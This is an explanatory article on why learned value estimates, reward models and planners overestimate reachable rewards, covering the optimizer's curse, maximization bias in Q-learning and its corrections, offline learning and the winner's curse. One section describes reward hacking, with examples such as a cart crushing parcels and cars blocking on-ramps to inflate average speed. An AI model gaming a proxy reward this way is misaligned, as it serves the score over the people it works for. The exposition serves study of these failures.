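# Do learned reward models and planners overestimate the rewards they can reach?

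## What does it mean to overestimate a reachable reward?

In reinforcement learning and automated planning, overestimation means predicting more reward from a course of action than it delivers. Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest numerical score, or reward. These agents play video games, control simulated robots and tune the answers of language models. Many of them choose actions by comparing estimated rewards, so an overestimate can determine which action the agent takes.

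For example, a warehouse cart might earn 10 points for every parcel it brings to the loading dock before the shift ends. Its software predicts that a trip to the far aisle will bring in nine parcels, worth 90 points, and sends the cart there. Over several hundred shifts, the trip earns 40 points on average, so the software has overestimated the trip's reward by 50 points.

### Basic terms

The 10 points are a reward, the number that scores a single outcome or step. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole course of action. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) gives the usual definition, in which later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives after k steps is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is a discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the setting in *STITCH-OPE* (2025), a study of how to judge policies from recorded data, a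 parcel that arrives after 100 steps counts for about 3.7 points instead of 10. The cart's 90 and 40 are undiscounted.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. The value of a situation or an action is the average return the agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy. Because value is an average, one bad shift can't show that the estimate is wrong, so the example needs several hundred shifts. Reachable reward is the return that some policy available to the agent would obtain in the real environment.

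The software can arrive at its 90 in more than one way. It may use a world model, which is a learned model that predicts what follows from an action (how long the drive takes, whether a door opens), together with a planner, which compares routes by their predicted return and picks one. Or it may use a learned value function, which maps a situation and an action directly to an expected return. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) calls methods of the first kind model-based and counts learned value functions among the model-free methods.

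Parcels can be counted by a fixed rule, but when nobody can write the score down as a rule, engineers train a reward model, a learned function that predicts how good an output or outcome is. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard recipe for language models. People compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. The reward model scores each answer, and training adjusts the scores to fit people's choices, using the formula 1/(1 + e^(−d)) to turn a score difference d into the probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance, and a two-point lead to 88%.

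### Errors of size and errors of reachability

The cart might reach the far aisle on every shift but find four parcels where the software predicted nine. This is an error of size, because the outcome is worth 40 instead of the estimated 90. Or the aisle might hold nine parcels as predicted, but its door might be open on only four shifts in nine, so that the cart comes back empty on the other five. The average reward is again 40 (4/9 × 90), but this is an error of reachability, because the software was right about the outcome's value and overestimated the chance of getting it. If the door never opens, no policy available to the cart can collect the nine parcels.

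A little algebra separates the two. Let G be the predicted worth of the outcome and g its real worth, let p be the predicted chance of reaching it and q the real chance, and suppose that failure earns nothing. The overestimate is

pG − qg = p(G − g) + g(p − q).

The term p(G − g) is the error of size, and g(p − q) is the error of reachability. Both can occur at once. If the aisle holds six parcels and the door is open on two out of three shifts, the return is again 40, and the missing 50 points are 30 from size and 20 from reachability. We can find this split from a log that records arrivals and contents separately, but not from the average return.

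Reachability errors affect planners that first propose a target state and then look for a way to reach it. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (2024) studies agents that generate unreachable targets, and adds an evaluator that estimates whether each target is feasible and rejects those it judges infeasible. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that if the evaluator's estimates are wrong, the planner can keep favouring impossible targets. If the estimates are accurate, the only remaining harm is the computing time used to generate and reject those targets.

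What an agent can reach also depends on which policies it can represent. *ConQUR* (2020) repeats a small example from Lu and colleagues (2018) in which the best possible policy takes the same action in every state, but the learner's function is too simple to express it. The best policy the function can express has a value of 0.5. Q-learning, a standard method that updates each estimate using the action that looks best in the next state, settles on a policy worth 0.3 under a range of rewards and discounts. Each update assumes a good choice in the next state without checking whether any single policy available to the learner could make all of those choices. The updates therefore credit the learner with a combination of actions it cannot carry out, even though no payoff has been misjudged.

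### Average error, error at the chosen option, and ranking

"The estimates are too high" can mean several things. Suppose the cart can go down any of three aisles, and two programs each estimate the value of every aisle.

| Route | True value | Program A's estimate | Program B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near aisle | 60 | 40 | 110 |
| Middle aisle | 50 | 20 | 100 |
| Far aisle | 40 | 90 | 90 |

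Program A's errors are −20, −30 and +50, which average zero. Yet the program picks the far aisle, predicts 90 and gets 40, so its error at the chosen option is 50. It also ranks the worst aisle first. Its regret, the true value of the best option minus the true value of the option chosen, is 60 − 40 = 20 points per shift. The optimizer's curse is this tendency to select the option with the largest overestimate.

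Program B's estimates are all 50 points too high, so its error is 50 both on average and at the option it chooses. But it ranks every option correctly, picks the near aisle, and has zero regret. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that if all values are uniformly higher, the preferences between actions don't change, and there is no reason to expect a worse policy. Adding 50 to every estimate doesn't change a bad ranking either, so program A would still send the cart to the far aisle.

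A constant overestimate preserves the ranking of options only if it applies to all of them. If the cart could also stay at the dock and do some other job of known value 70, program B would compare an inflated 110 with an accurate 70 and choose wrongly. Adding a constant to every reward, rather than to every return, can also change the ranking because it adds more to longer plans. One extra point per step adds 60 to a plan of sixty steps and 20 to a plan of twenty, which can easily reverse their order.

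Human comparisons determine only the differences between a reward model's scores, so, as Liu and colleagues note, adding the same amount to every score leaves the fit to the data unchanged. The amount can even vary from question to question, because people compare answers to the same question. A raw score of 90 can therefore be too high or too low only relative to a reference point, such as the score of the answer the untuned language model would have given.

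Researchers who estimate the value of policies from recorded data measure these matters separately. *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2021) uses absolute error (how far the estimates are from the true values), rank correlation (how well they order the policies) and regret@k (how far the best of the k top-rated policies falls short of the best of all), and notes that absolute error does not directly measure usefulness for ranking. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) reports the same three measures, with k set to 1. On the warehouse figures, program A has a lower average absolute error than program B (33 points against 50), but does worse on rank correlation (−0.5 against a perfect 1) and on regret. Absolute error also drops the sign, so it cannot show whether a method overestimates or underestimates.

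### Measuring overestimation

The direct measure of overestimation is predicted return minus realised return, with the sign kept. While an agent was learning to control a simulated robot, Fujimoto and colleagues averaged its learned value function's estimates over 10,000 states. They compared this figure with the average discounted return over 1,000 episodes in which the agent followed its current policy. Using many episodes matters most when success is rare. In the version of the warehouse with the unreliable door, one shift yields either 90 or nothing, and even an average over 100 shifts has a standard error of about 4.5 points.

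A value estimate should also be compared with the return of the policy it describes, because a value is defined for a particular policy. van Hasselt and colleagues tracked the estimates of agents learning Atari games and compared them with the return that the best learned policies collected after training. This comparison is fair at the end of training, but earlier estimates describe policies that the agent has since replaced. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) avoids this mismatch by using the returns that follow the agent's own actions during training. Each return is an unbiased estimate of the true value of the action that led to it, so the average gap between estimated values and returns over many such pairs estimates the bias.

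Measuring overestimation requires a trustworthy record of the reward the agent obtained. Atari games and simulators record this reward, so a researcher can subtract it from the predicted reward. The cart's world model can't be used to check its own prediction, because it would return 90 again. Similarly, a reward model can't be used to check its own grades for outputs that were chosen because it graded them highly. Such cases need two scores. The proxy reward is the score the system optimises, and the gold reward is a better score that researchers use to check the result, such as fresh human judgement.

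### The difference from reward hacking

Suppose the dock's counter awards 10 points for any parcel, but the warehouse owner cares about intact ones. The cart takes a fast, rough route and delivers nine parcels, but crushes five of them. The planner correctly predicted that the counter would show 90 points, but the owner received only 40 points' worth of goods. Researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor results by the true standard.

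In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally define a proxy and a true reward as hackable if they rank some two policies in opposite order. Their example is a robot that could clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner, under a proxy that gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. The proxy scores cleaning only the attic at 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen at 0, while the owner values these plans at 1 and 2. A robot that picks the attic gets a proxy reward of 1, which is also what the clean attic is worth to the owner. The proxy overestimates nothing in this example, and the whole loss comes from undervaluing the bedroom and kitchen.

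*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a different criterion, under which a policy optimised for the proxy is reward hacking if it earns less true reward than some baseline policy. In its traffic example, the proxy is average speed. Autonomous cars learn to block a motorway's on-ramps, which stops the waiting cars completely but lets the motorway traffic flow, so average speed really does rise. But the true reward is lower than with ordinary human driving.

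Usage is not settled, however. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking as the case where the proxy greatly exceeds the true reward for some action in some state, which makes it a kind of overestimation. Stating what each estimate is compared with removes the confusion. When both rewards share a scale, the gap between prediction and gold reward is the sum of a forecasting error (predicted proxy minus realised proxy) and a proxy error (realised proxy minus gold). The gap was all forecasting error for the original cart, which missed its predicted 90, and all proxy error for the parcel-crushing cart. A high score from a reward model for a bad answer is a proxy error, even if the system that optimises against the model forecasts that score exactly.

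### Fixed data and online learning

An agent that learns online keeps acting while it learns. If the cart tries the far aisle and comes back with 40 points, its software lowers the estimate. In the fixed-data setting, also called offline, the agent learns from a finished dataset that another policy collected, and it can't try actions itself. Prudencio and colleagues say this is attractive in healthcare, robotics and autonomous driving, where experiments can be costly or dangerous. They also note that it is hard to tell good behaviour from lucky behaviour, which bears directly on overestimation. If the warehouse's log contains a single trip to the far aisle, on a day when the door happened to be open, the agent has no other data to show that 90 is too high.

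Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain why overestimation is so harmful when an agent learns offline, from a fixed dataset. Training pushes the policy towards actions with high estimated values, including actions that the dataset hardly covers and whose estimates are mistakenly high. An agent learning online would try such an action and observe its actual value, but an offline agent can't, so the error remains. On one dataset from a simulated hopping robot, a common safeguard that takes the lower of two learned estimates still predicted values 3.7 million above the true return. Their proposed method, which deliberately lowers the estimates, predicted values 43 below it.

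Choosing by deliberately low estimates is called pessimism, and choosing by deliberately high ones is called optimism. Both are design decisions, whereas overestimation is an error. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, argue for pessimism with fixed data because over- and underestimates affect regret differently. The size of an underestimate is by itself a poor guide to the quality of the policy. *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization* (2022) compares its own method with that of Kumar and colleagues on three datasets from the hopping robot. On two of them, its method underestimated by more on average (172 against 143, and 114 against 80), but its policies performed significantly better.

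The two-stage training of language models that Liu and colleagues describe combines online learning with learning from a fixed dataset. The language model learns online in that it keeps producing new answers and receiving scores for them. The reward model that produces those scores has already learned from its set of human comparisons. Unless people judge some of the new answers, it gets no evidence that a score was too high, however long the language model trains.

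## Why does the best-looking option tend to disappoint?

In the warehouse example, program A sent the cart to the one aisle it had overestimated, even though its errors averaged zero. Over many such choices, the program will on average overestimate the option it picks, because an option is more likely to be picked when its error is positive.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper about decision analysis, in which an analyst estimates the value of each alternative and recommends the highest. Harrison and March had described the same pattern in managers' decisions in 1984 and called it postdecision surprise. Capen, Clapp and Campbell had written about a related effect in auctions in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology* in 1971. When several companies bid for the same oil field, the one with the highest estimate tends to win and to pay too much, which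 economists call the winner's curse. The optimizer's curse differs in that a single analyst estimates the values of many alternatives, rather than many bidders estimating the value of one. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, treat the two as the same failure, and many researchers use either name.

### Deriving the curse

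Let μ_i be the true value of option i and V_i its estimate. The estimates are unbiased, so if the analyst could repeat the estimation many times, V_i would average μ_i. Let i* be the option with the highest estimate. Then

E[V_i*] = E[max V_i] ≥ max E[V_i] = max μ_i ≥ E[μ_i*].

The first inequality holds because the highest estimate in every repetition is at least as high as the estimate of the truly best option, so it is also at least as high on average. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages. The last inequality holds because no option is worth more than the best one. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) uses the same comparison to prove the result in two lines.

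The chain also divides the expected overestimate into the expected regret and the amount by which the winning estimate exceeds the true value of the best option. Both parts are zero if the best option always gets the highest estimate.

Suppose the cart can choose between two aisles, each worth 50 points, and each estimate is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is 60 in three cases out of four, so the winning estimate averages 55, but the cart gets 50. Smith and Winkler use an example of this form to show the effect of correlation. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the winning estimate is 60 half the time and 40 half the time, and the bias disappears. If they always err in opposite directions, the winning estimate is always 60. Shared errors are common in practice. For instance, alternative plans for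 developing an oil field may all rely on one estimate of how much oil it holds.

### How large the overestimate is

Smith and Winkler calculated the expected overestimate for up to ten options with equal true values and independent, normally distributed errors. The table extends their figures to 100 and 1,000 options, with all overestimates in standard deviations of the error. The last column gives the overestimate for errors with the same standard deviation but a two-sided exponential distribution, which makes large errors more common.

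| Number of options | Normal errors | √(2 ln n) | Two-sided exponential errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 3.18 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 4.80 |

If every aisle is worth 50 points and the errors have a standard deviation of 20, a planner that compares ten aisles will predict about 81 points on average, rising to about 100 points if it compares 100 aisles. The same calculation applies to a system that samples 100 answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score.

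With normal errors, the expected overestimate grows slowly with the number of options, n. The chance that an error exceeds t standard deviations falls roughly as e^(−t²/2), and the largest of n errors tends to lie near the point that only one in n exceeds. Setting e^(−t²/2) equal to 1/n gives t = √(2 ln n). This is too high for moderate n, as the table shows, but it gets the growth about right. Going from 100 options to 1,000 adds only about 0.7 standard deviations. For normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, √(2 ln n) is also an upper limit on the expected overestimate, regardless of how the true values differ or how the errors are correlated.

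The largest error grows slowly with the number of options, n, only if large errors are rare enough. If the probability of an error larger than t falls exponentially with t, as in the last column, the largest error grows roughly in proportion to ln n. If that probability falls as a power of t, such as 1/t³, the largest error grows as the cube root of n, so a thousand times as many options makes it about ten times as large. A longer search can then produce very large overestimates.

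In Smith and Winkler's examples, disappointment is greatest when all the options have equal true values. It is smaller when one option is clearly better than the rest, because that option is usually chosen and its own estimate is unbiased. Their original figures for three options with true values spaced Δ apart were wrong. The correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that the disappointment is considerably larger and shrinks more slowly as Δ grows. When Δ is one standard deviation, the disappointment is 0.54 rather than 0.22, even though the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. When Δ is two standard deviations, it is 0.21 rather than 0.05. The original figures match the first part of the overestimate described above, the excess over the best option's true value, and appear to omit the regret.

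### Correcting the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. It combines each estimate with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what such options are usually worth. Suppose true values have mean m and standard deviation τ, the errors have standard deviation σ, and both are normal. The corrected estimate is

m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (V − m).

This moves the raw estimate towards the prior mean, which statisticians call shrinkage. The noisier the estimate, the further it moves.

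In an example with 100 options, the prior has a mean of 0, and both the prior and the noise have a standard deviation of 1. The raw estimates contain both sources of variation, so their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of them averages 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.55. The shrinkage factor is 1/2, so the corrected estimate averages about 1.77, which is also the average true value of the chosen option. That is better than picking at random, which yields 0 on average. But the best of the 100 options is worth 2.51 on average, so the average regret is about 0.7.

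When all estimates are equally noisy and share a prior, the correction improves the forecast but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the choice stays the same. When some estimates are noisier than others, the correction can also change the choice. Under the same prior, an estimate of 3 with a noise standard deviation of 2 shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 1.5 with a noise standard deviation of 0.5 shrinks only to 1.2. The second option is the better choice, although its raw estimate is half as high.

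The curse disappears because the corrected estimate is already the average true value of an option, given all the estimates. The choice depends only on those estimates, so learning which option won adds no information about its value. In the example, options with a corrected estimate of 1.5 have an average true value of 1.5. The derivation above doesn't apply to corrected estimates because it assumed that estimates average out to the truth for each fixed true value. An option truly worth 3 gets a corrected estimate of only 1.5 on average.

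This holds only if the prior is right. Suppose the analyst in the example believes that true values have a standard deviation of 2, when it is really 1. The shrinkage factor becomes 0.8, the forecast for the winner is about 2.84, and the analyst is disappointed by about 1.06. If the analyst assumes 0.5 instead, the factor is 0.2 and the forecast is about 0.71, which is too low by the same amount. The prior mean matters too, since an analyst who assumes a mean of 1 instead of 0 will predict about 2.27 for the winner. An extremely wide prior hardly changes the raw estimates, so nearly all of the curse remains.

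Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian remedy because the analyst may have no good source for these distributions. One answer is to estimate the prior from the options themselves, using a hierarchical model. For example, a company that has run several hundred experiments can estimate how much the true effects vary by taking the spread of the results and subtracting the known noise. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, both Smith and Winkler and a paper on decision trees from the following year used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) adds a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment, so an unusual result need not shrink by the same proportion as the others. This gives some protection when a single prior fits the experiments poorly.

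Ben-Haim also describes a method that needs no prior. The decision-maker sets a minimum acceptable value, then picks the option that can tolerate the largest error, relative to its typical error, before falling below that minimum. Suppose one aisle is estimated at 90 points with a typical error of 30, and another at 70 with a typical error of 10. If the cart needs 50 points, the first aisle can tolerate an error about 1.3 times its typical size and the second an error twice its typical size, so the second is safer. If the cart needs 65 points, the first is safer. This method still requires knowing the typical size of each error, and it doesn't correct the forecast of the return.

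Outside ordinary decision analysis, Holden Karnofsky uses shrinkage to argue against taking claims of enormous payoffs at face value. When a learning rule takes the maximum of noisy value estimates without correction, the resulting overestimate is called maximization bias.

### Goodhart's law and the size of errors

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people select for it. In the law's regressional form, the measure equals the true value plus an error, so selecting for a high measure also selects for a high error. In the example of the 100 options, the winner's raw estimate of 3.55 is half true value and half error.

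This form of Goodhart's law is fairly harmless when both the true values and the errors are normally distributed. In the example, each extra point of estimated value still comes with half a point of true value on average, so selecting from more options always helps. But selecting from more options can hurt if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution.

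Suppose one estimate in a hundred comes from a faulty sensor whose errors have a standard deviation of 10, while the other errors still have a standard deviation of 1. An option with an estimate of 3 then has a true value of about 1.5 on average, but one with an estimate of 10 averages only about 0.1, because such a high estimate almost always comes from the faulty sensor. An agent that picks the highest of ten estimates gets an average true value of about 1.0. If it picks the highest of 1,000, it gets only about 0.25 on average, while the estimate for the option it picks is typically around 15. A correct Bayesian analysis would discount the extreme estimates, but one that assumed normal errors would shrink them far too little.

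### Why an accurate model can still promise too much

When researchers use the same data to choose a decision and to score it, the score tends to be too good. The usual remedy is to set aside some data for scoring, or to use cross-validation, which repeats the split with different parts of the data. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, link the problem to overfitting and derive a formula that estimates the bias and subtracts it. They tested it on a portfolio of 40 assets, chosen using 100 observations to minimise a measure of risk. The plain average over the data underestimated the risk, and five-fold cross-validation overestimated it because each round used less data to choose the portfolio. Their formula gave an estimate close to the true risk.

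Such corrections deal mainly with random noise. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) argue in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that the more serious problem is systematic error in the model that predicts what other decisions would have achieved. They collected 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that used data to improve a decision and reported the gain. In 53 of them, the gain was a prediction from a fitted model, and in 35 of those, the researchers used the same model to choose the decision. The most common defence, given in 25 papers, was that the model predicted well.

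One of their mathematical examples shows why that defence fails. In warehouse terms, suppose the cart's reward rises in proportion to its speed, reaches 100 points at 99% of top speed, and then falls steeply to zero at top speed because the parcels fall off. The software fits a straight line through zero to an unlimited log of shifts at random speeds. The line explains 96% of the variation in reward, on old and new shifts alike. But its highest prediction is 99.5 points at top speed, where the actual reward is zero. Using half the log to choose the speed and the other half to score it doesn't help, because both halves give the same line.

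A more flexible model could fit the drop, but engineers have to restrain flexible models to keep them from fitting noise, and this restraint, called regularization, can cause the same problem. In another of the paper's examples, a refugee's job prospects depend on a personal score x and not on whether they live in city A or city B. Nearly all past refugees went to B, so the data barely show whether x matters in both cities or only in B. Ridge regression, a standard form of regularization, splits the effect evenly between these two explanations. It predicts bx in city B and bx/2 in city A, where b is the true strength of the effect. The model therefore predicts that people with negative scores will do better in A, and that sending them there will produce an average gain of about 0.2b per refugee, when the true gain is zero.

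Retraining on fresh data reproduces this error, because it comes from the regularization rather than from noise. As the dataset grows, the error persists only if city A's share of past placements keeps shrinking. If the share stays fixed and the model family contains the truth, the error eventually disappears.

Bastani and colleagues then built a simulation modeled on the real assignment of refugees to American cities. They made each person's chance of a job depend on the person and on the city, but not on the match between them, so no assignment can raise the expected employment rate when every city is full. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, used them to assign 1,000 more to 43 locations, and ran the evaluation 250 times for each type of model. With the method from an influential 2018 study by Bansak and colleagues, the models predicted an employment gain of around 60%. Published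 studies of refugee matching had reported gains of 22–75%.

Retraining the models on resampled data, a common test of stability, didn't reliably remove the false gain. Resampled versions of a regularized regression showed as much bias as the original. Resampling a type of random forest removed most of the bias in this simulation, but not in other versions of the simulation that the researchers tried.

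These results show that the method can estimate a large gain when there is none. Bastani and colleagues point out that the results don't show the published assignments were ineffective. After receiving their criticism, Bansak and colleagues estimated the gains again without relying on predicted outcomes.

Held-out accuracy fails as a check because it averages over the decisions people made in the past. An optimizer picks the options with the highest predictions, which may lie where past data are scarce. The same problem affected Kumar and colleagues' offline agents on actions their dataset hardly covered. The problem is worst with a medium amount of data, enough to train a model that looks accurate but too little to check its recommendations directly.

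### Choosing a policy that can be checked

The direct check, inverse probability weighting, uses only the people who happened to receive the treatment that the new policy recommends, and weights each by one divided by the probability of receiving that treatment. The estimate is unbiased if past assignment was random with known probabilities and the outcomes used for the check played no part in choosing the policy. But it can be very noisy when few people match the new policy. With 43 locations of equal size, only about 23 refugees in 1,000 would match by chance. In the simulation, the estimates were right on average but varied too much to show whether a particular assignment worked.

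Bastani and colleagues (2025) propose accounting for this later check when choosing the policy. Their method searches for policies with both a high expected gain and a high expected z-score, the estimated gain divided by its standard error. It first trains a model to predict the average and variability of each outcome. It then finds the policies with the best trade-offs, selects one, and evaluates it by inverse probability weighting on outcomes it hasn't used.

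Most of these policies assign treatments at random, and they change the old probabilities more where the predicted benefit is large and the outcomes are less noisy. In one of the paper's examples, two people benefit equally from a treatment, but one has noisier outcomes. Suppose that person's outcomes are ten times as noisy, and a trial treated each person with probability 1/2. Always treating both gives the largest expected gain and an expected z-score of about 2. Always treating the person with less noisy outcomes, while keeping the other's probability close to 1/2, raises the expected z-score to about 10 but gives up about half of the expected gain.

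The researchers report that in simulations their method found statistically convincing improvements where ordinary optimization failed. The method still relies on a fitted model to propose a policy, so the policy may be poor. But the final estimate of the gain comes from real outcomes, so errors in the model don't bias it. The method also needs past data in which chance partly determined who received which treatment. If the warehouse had always sent its cart down the same aisle, the log would contain no outcomes for checking a plan to use another aisle.

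## Do agents that learn values from experience overestimate them?

Agents that learn values from experience usually overestimate them. An analyst who compares ten options faces the optimizer's curse once, but these agents face it at every update, because they take a maximum over noisy estimates and then train other estimates on the result. Researchers have known about this since the early 1990s and have developed several corrections, some of which can make the estimates too low.

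### Where the maximum enters

Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in situation s. After each action, the agent observes a reward r and a new situation s′, and computes the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where γ is the discount factor and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. It then moves Q(s, a) a small part of the way towards this target. Only r comes from experience. The rest of the target is another estimate, and researchers call this way of learning bootstrapping.

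Suppose the warehouse cart drives to a junction, which earns nothing, and can then enter either of two aisles worth 50 points each. If its estimates for the aisles are 60 and 40, the target for driving to the junction is 60 (ignoring the discount). The two errors average to zero, but the target is still 10 points too high because it uses only the higher estimate.

This excess is the maximization bias. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated its size for m equally good actions whose errors are independent and spread evenly between −e and e. The expected overestimate in one update is

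γ × e × (m − 1)/(m + 1).

This follows from rescaling the errors to lie between 0 and 1, where the largest of m errors averages m/(m + 1). Undoing the rescaling gives 2e × m/(m + 1) − e, which equals e(m − 1)/(m + 1). The discount then multiplies this by γ. Before discounting, the bias is a third of e for two actions and about 0.82e for ten.

As in Smith and Winkler's examples, the bias is largest when the options are equally good. It is zero if one action is better than all the others by more than 2e. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected a large bias in navigation, where many moves lead to about equally good places, and a small one in games where only a few moves are good.

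Agents can overestimate values even when their errors are not random or independent. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that if m actions have equal true value and the errors in their estimates add up to zero, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), where C is the average squared error. With ten actions and C = 1, the overestimate is at least 0.33.

They also fitted polynomials to the exact true values of ten equally good actions at a few sampled states, leaving out a different pair of neighbouring states for each action. The highest of the ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial could fit all the sampled points exactly, but it was less accurate between them and produced larger overestimates. Gaps in an agent's experience can therefore cause overestimation even when every observation is accurate.

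### How bootstrapping compounds the error

With ten actions, e = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bias is about 0.81 per update. The agent then uses the inflated estimate in the target for the preceding action, where another maximum adds another 0.81. After k such stages, the total is

0.81 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99^(k−1)).

The total bias is 7.7 after 10 stages and 51 after 100, and it approaches 81. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can have a value above 100, so the bias can approach about four-fifths of the range of possible values. With γ = 0.9, the total bias approaches only about 7.4.

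The figure of 81 applies when all actions are equally good at every step and each maximum is taken over new, independent errors of the same size. Few real problems are like this. But even a smaller bias can mislead the agent, because bootstrapping adds it once per step. The bias then acts like an extra reward for each step, which makes longer routes look better.

Thrun and Schwartz worked this out for an agent that earns 1 on reaching a goal and nothing before. The last action on the path is worth 1, and discounting should make earlier actions worth less. If each maximum adds c before discounting, the estimate for the action one step earlier is γ(1 + c), where γ is the discount factor. This exceeds 1 when γ is greater than 1/(1 + c), and the agent then values being further from the goal more than being close to it. With five actions and e = 0.1, this happens when γ is above about 0.94.

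They also considered an agent that has already learned every value on the path except the first. On a path of 60 steps with five actions, they expected learning to fail unless e was below 0.0094, less than 1% of the goal's reward.

Their experiments used a simulated robot that had to get past an obstacle to reach a goal. The most successful learning method they tried worked at moderate discount factors but failed completely at 0.98 and above. With one type of neural network, learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no return could exceed 1.

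One remedy they suggested is to use more observed rewards in each target. If the agent in the example with ten actions added up ten real rewards before taking a maximum, the maximum would add bias only once every ten steps, and the total bias would approach 7.7 instead of 81. But those ten rewards depend on the policy that collected them, which may be worse than the policy the agent is trying to learn.

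### The first large test

In 2015, van Hasselt and colleagues tested whether the bias mattered in practice. They trained DQN, a version of Q-learning that stores its estimates in a neural network, on six Atari games with six random seeds per game. Each run covered 200 million frames and took about a week on one graphics processor. They considered this a favourable case for Q-learning because the network could fit complicated functions and the games contained no randomness.

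DQN's estimates still ended up consistently higher than the returns its policies obtained. In two games, the gap was so large that the researchers plotted the estimates on a logarithmic scale. The agents' scores in those games fell when the overestimates began.

The timing alone doesn't prove that the overestimates caused the drop. The modified agent, Double DQN, provides better evidence because it changes only how the target is computed. Its estimates were much closer to the returns it obtained, its learning was more stable, and it scored much higher on several games.

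### Double and clipped Q-learning

Double DQN adapts double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010. The original method keeps two value estimates, A and B, and trains them on different experiences. To update A, the agent finds the action with the highest value under A in the new situation, but uses B's value for that action in the target. To update B, it swaps their roles. If B's errors are independent of A's, they don't affect which action the agent chooses using A, so B's value for that action is right on average.

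The target can still be too low, because A sometimes picks the wrong action. Suppose one aisle is worth 50 points and the other 55, and each estimate is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 too low. In one case out of four, A picks the worse aisle because its estimate is 60 and the better aisle's is 45. B's score averages 50 in that case and 55 in the other three. The average target is therefore 53.75, which is the true average value of A's choices but 1.25 points less than the better aisle is worth.

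Clipped double Q-learning lowers the target further by using the lower of A's and B's scores for A's chosen action. Fujimoto and colleagues introduced it in 2018 as part of TD3, an algorithm for problems with continuous actions, such as robot control. *ADDQ* (Döring, Wille and colleagues, 2025) writes it as ordinary Q-learning plus a correction that is never positive.

| Target for reaching the junction | Average | Compared with the better aisle (55) |
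|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 58.75 | +3.75 |
| Double Q-learning | 53.75 | −1.25 |
| Clipped double Q-learning | 51.25 | −3.75 |

When there are infinitely many possible actions, TD3 can't compare them all, so it trains one network, the actor, to propose actions that score highly with another network, the critic. It keeps two critics and uses the lower of their scores in the target. If the actor's proposals were unrelated to either critic's errors, and those errors were independent and normally distributed, the lower score would be 0.56 standard deviations too low on average. Bootstrapping would compound this underestimate just as it compounds an overestimate. In practice, the actor learns to find actions that a critic scores too highly, which pushes the estimate up, and which effect is larger depends on the task.

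Döring and colleagues describe a problem in which Q-learning and double Q-learning can both fail. The agent first chooses between two sides, then picks one of several actions with random rewards. If rewards on the worse side vary more, Q-learning can overestimate the value of that side, while double Q-learning can underestimate the value of a side worth choosing.

For Q-learning, they proved a lower bound on the bias that shrinks only with the square root of the number of tries. With ten equally good actions, a reward standard deviation of 20 points and γ = 0.99, the estimate is at least 2 points too high after 100 tries of each action, and at least 1 point too high after 400. Their method estimates how much each action's returns vary and applies double Q-learning's correction more strongly where the variation is large.

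### Using the policy's own actions

An agent can also avoid taking the maximum by using the average value of the actions its current policy would take. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (Omura, Ota and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of target in a small simulated problem, with random noise added to the values in both. Estimates trained with the maximum rose towards the optimal values sooner but settled above them. Using the policy's own actions led to little bias, but the estimates rose more slowly because the policy had to improve before its value could.

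The researchers then trained agents that start with something close to the maximum and move gradually to the average. On ten simulated movement tasks, this raised the mean score after 3 million steps from 493 to 740 for TD3 and from 658 to 746 for SAC, another common actor-critic algorithm.

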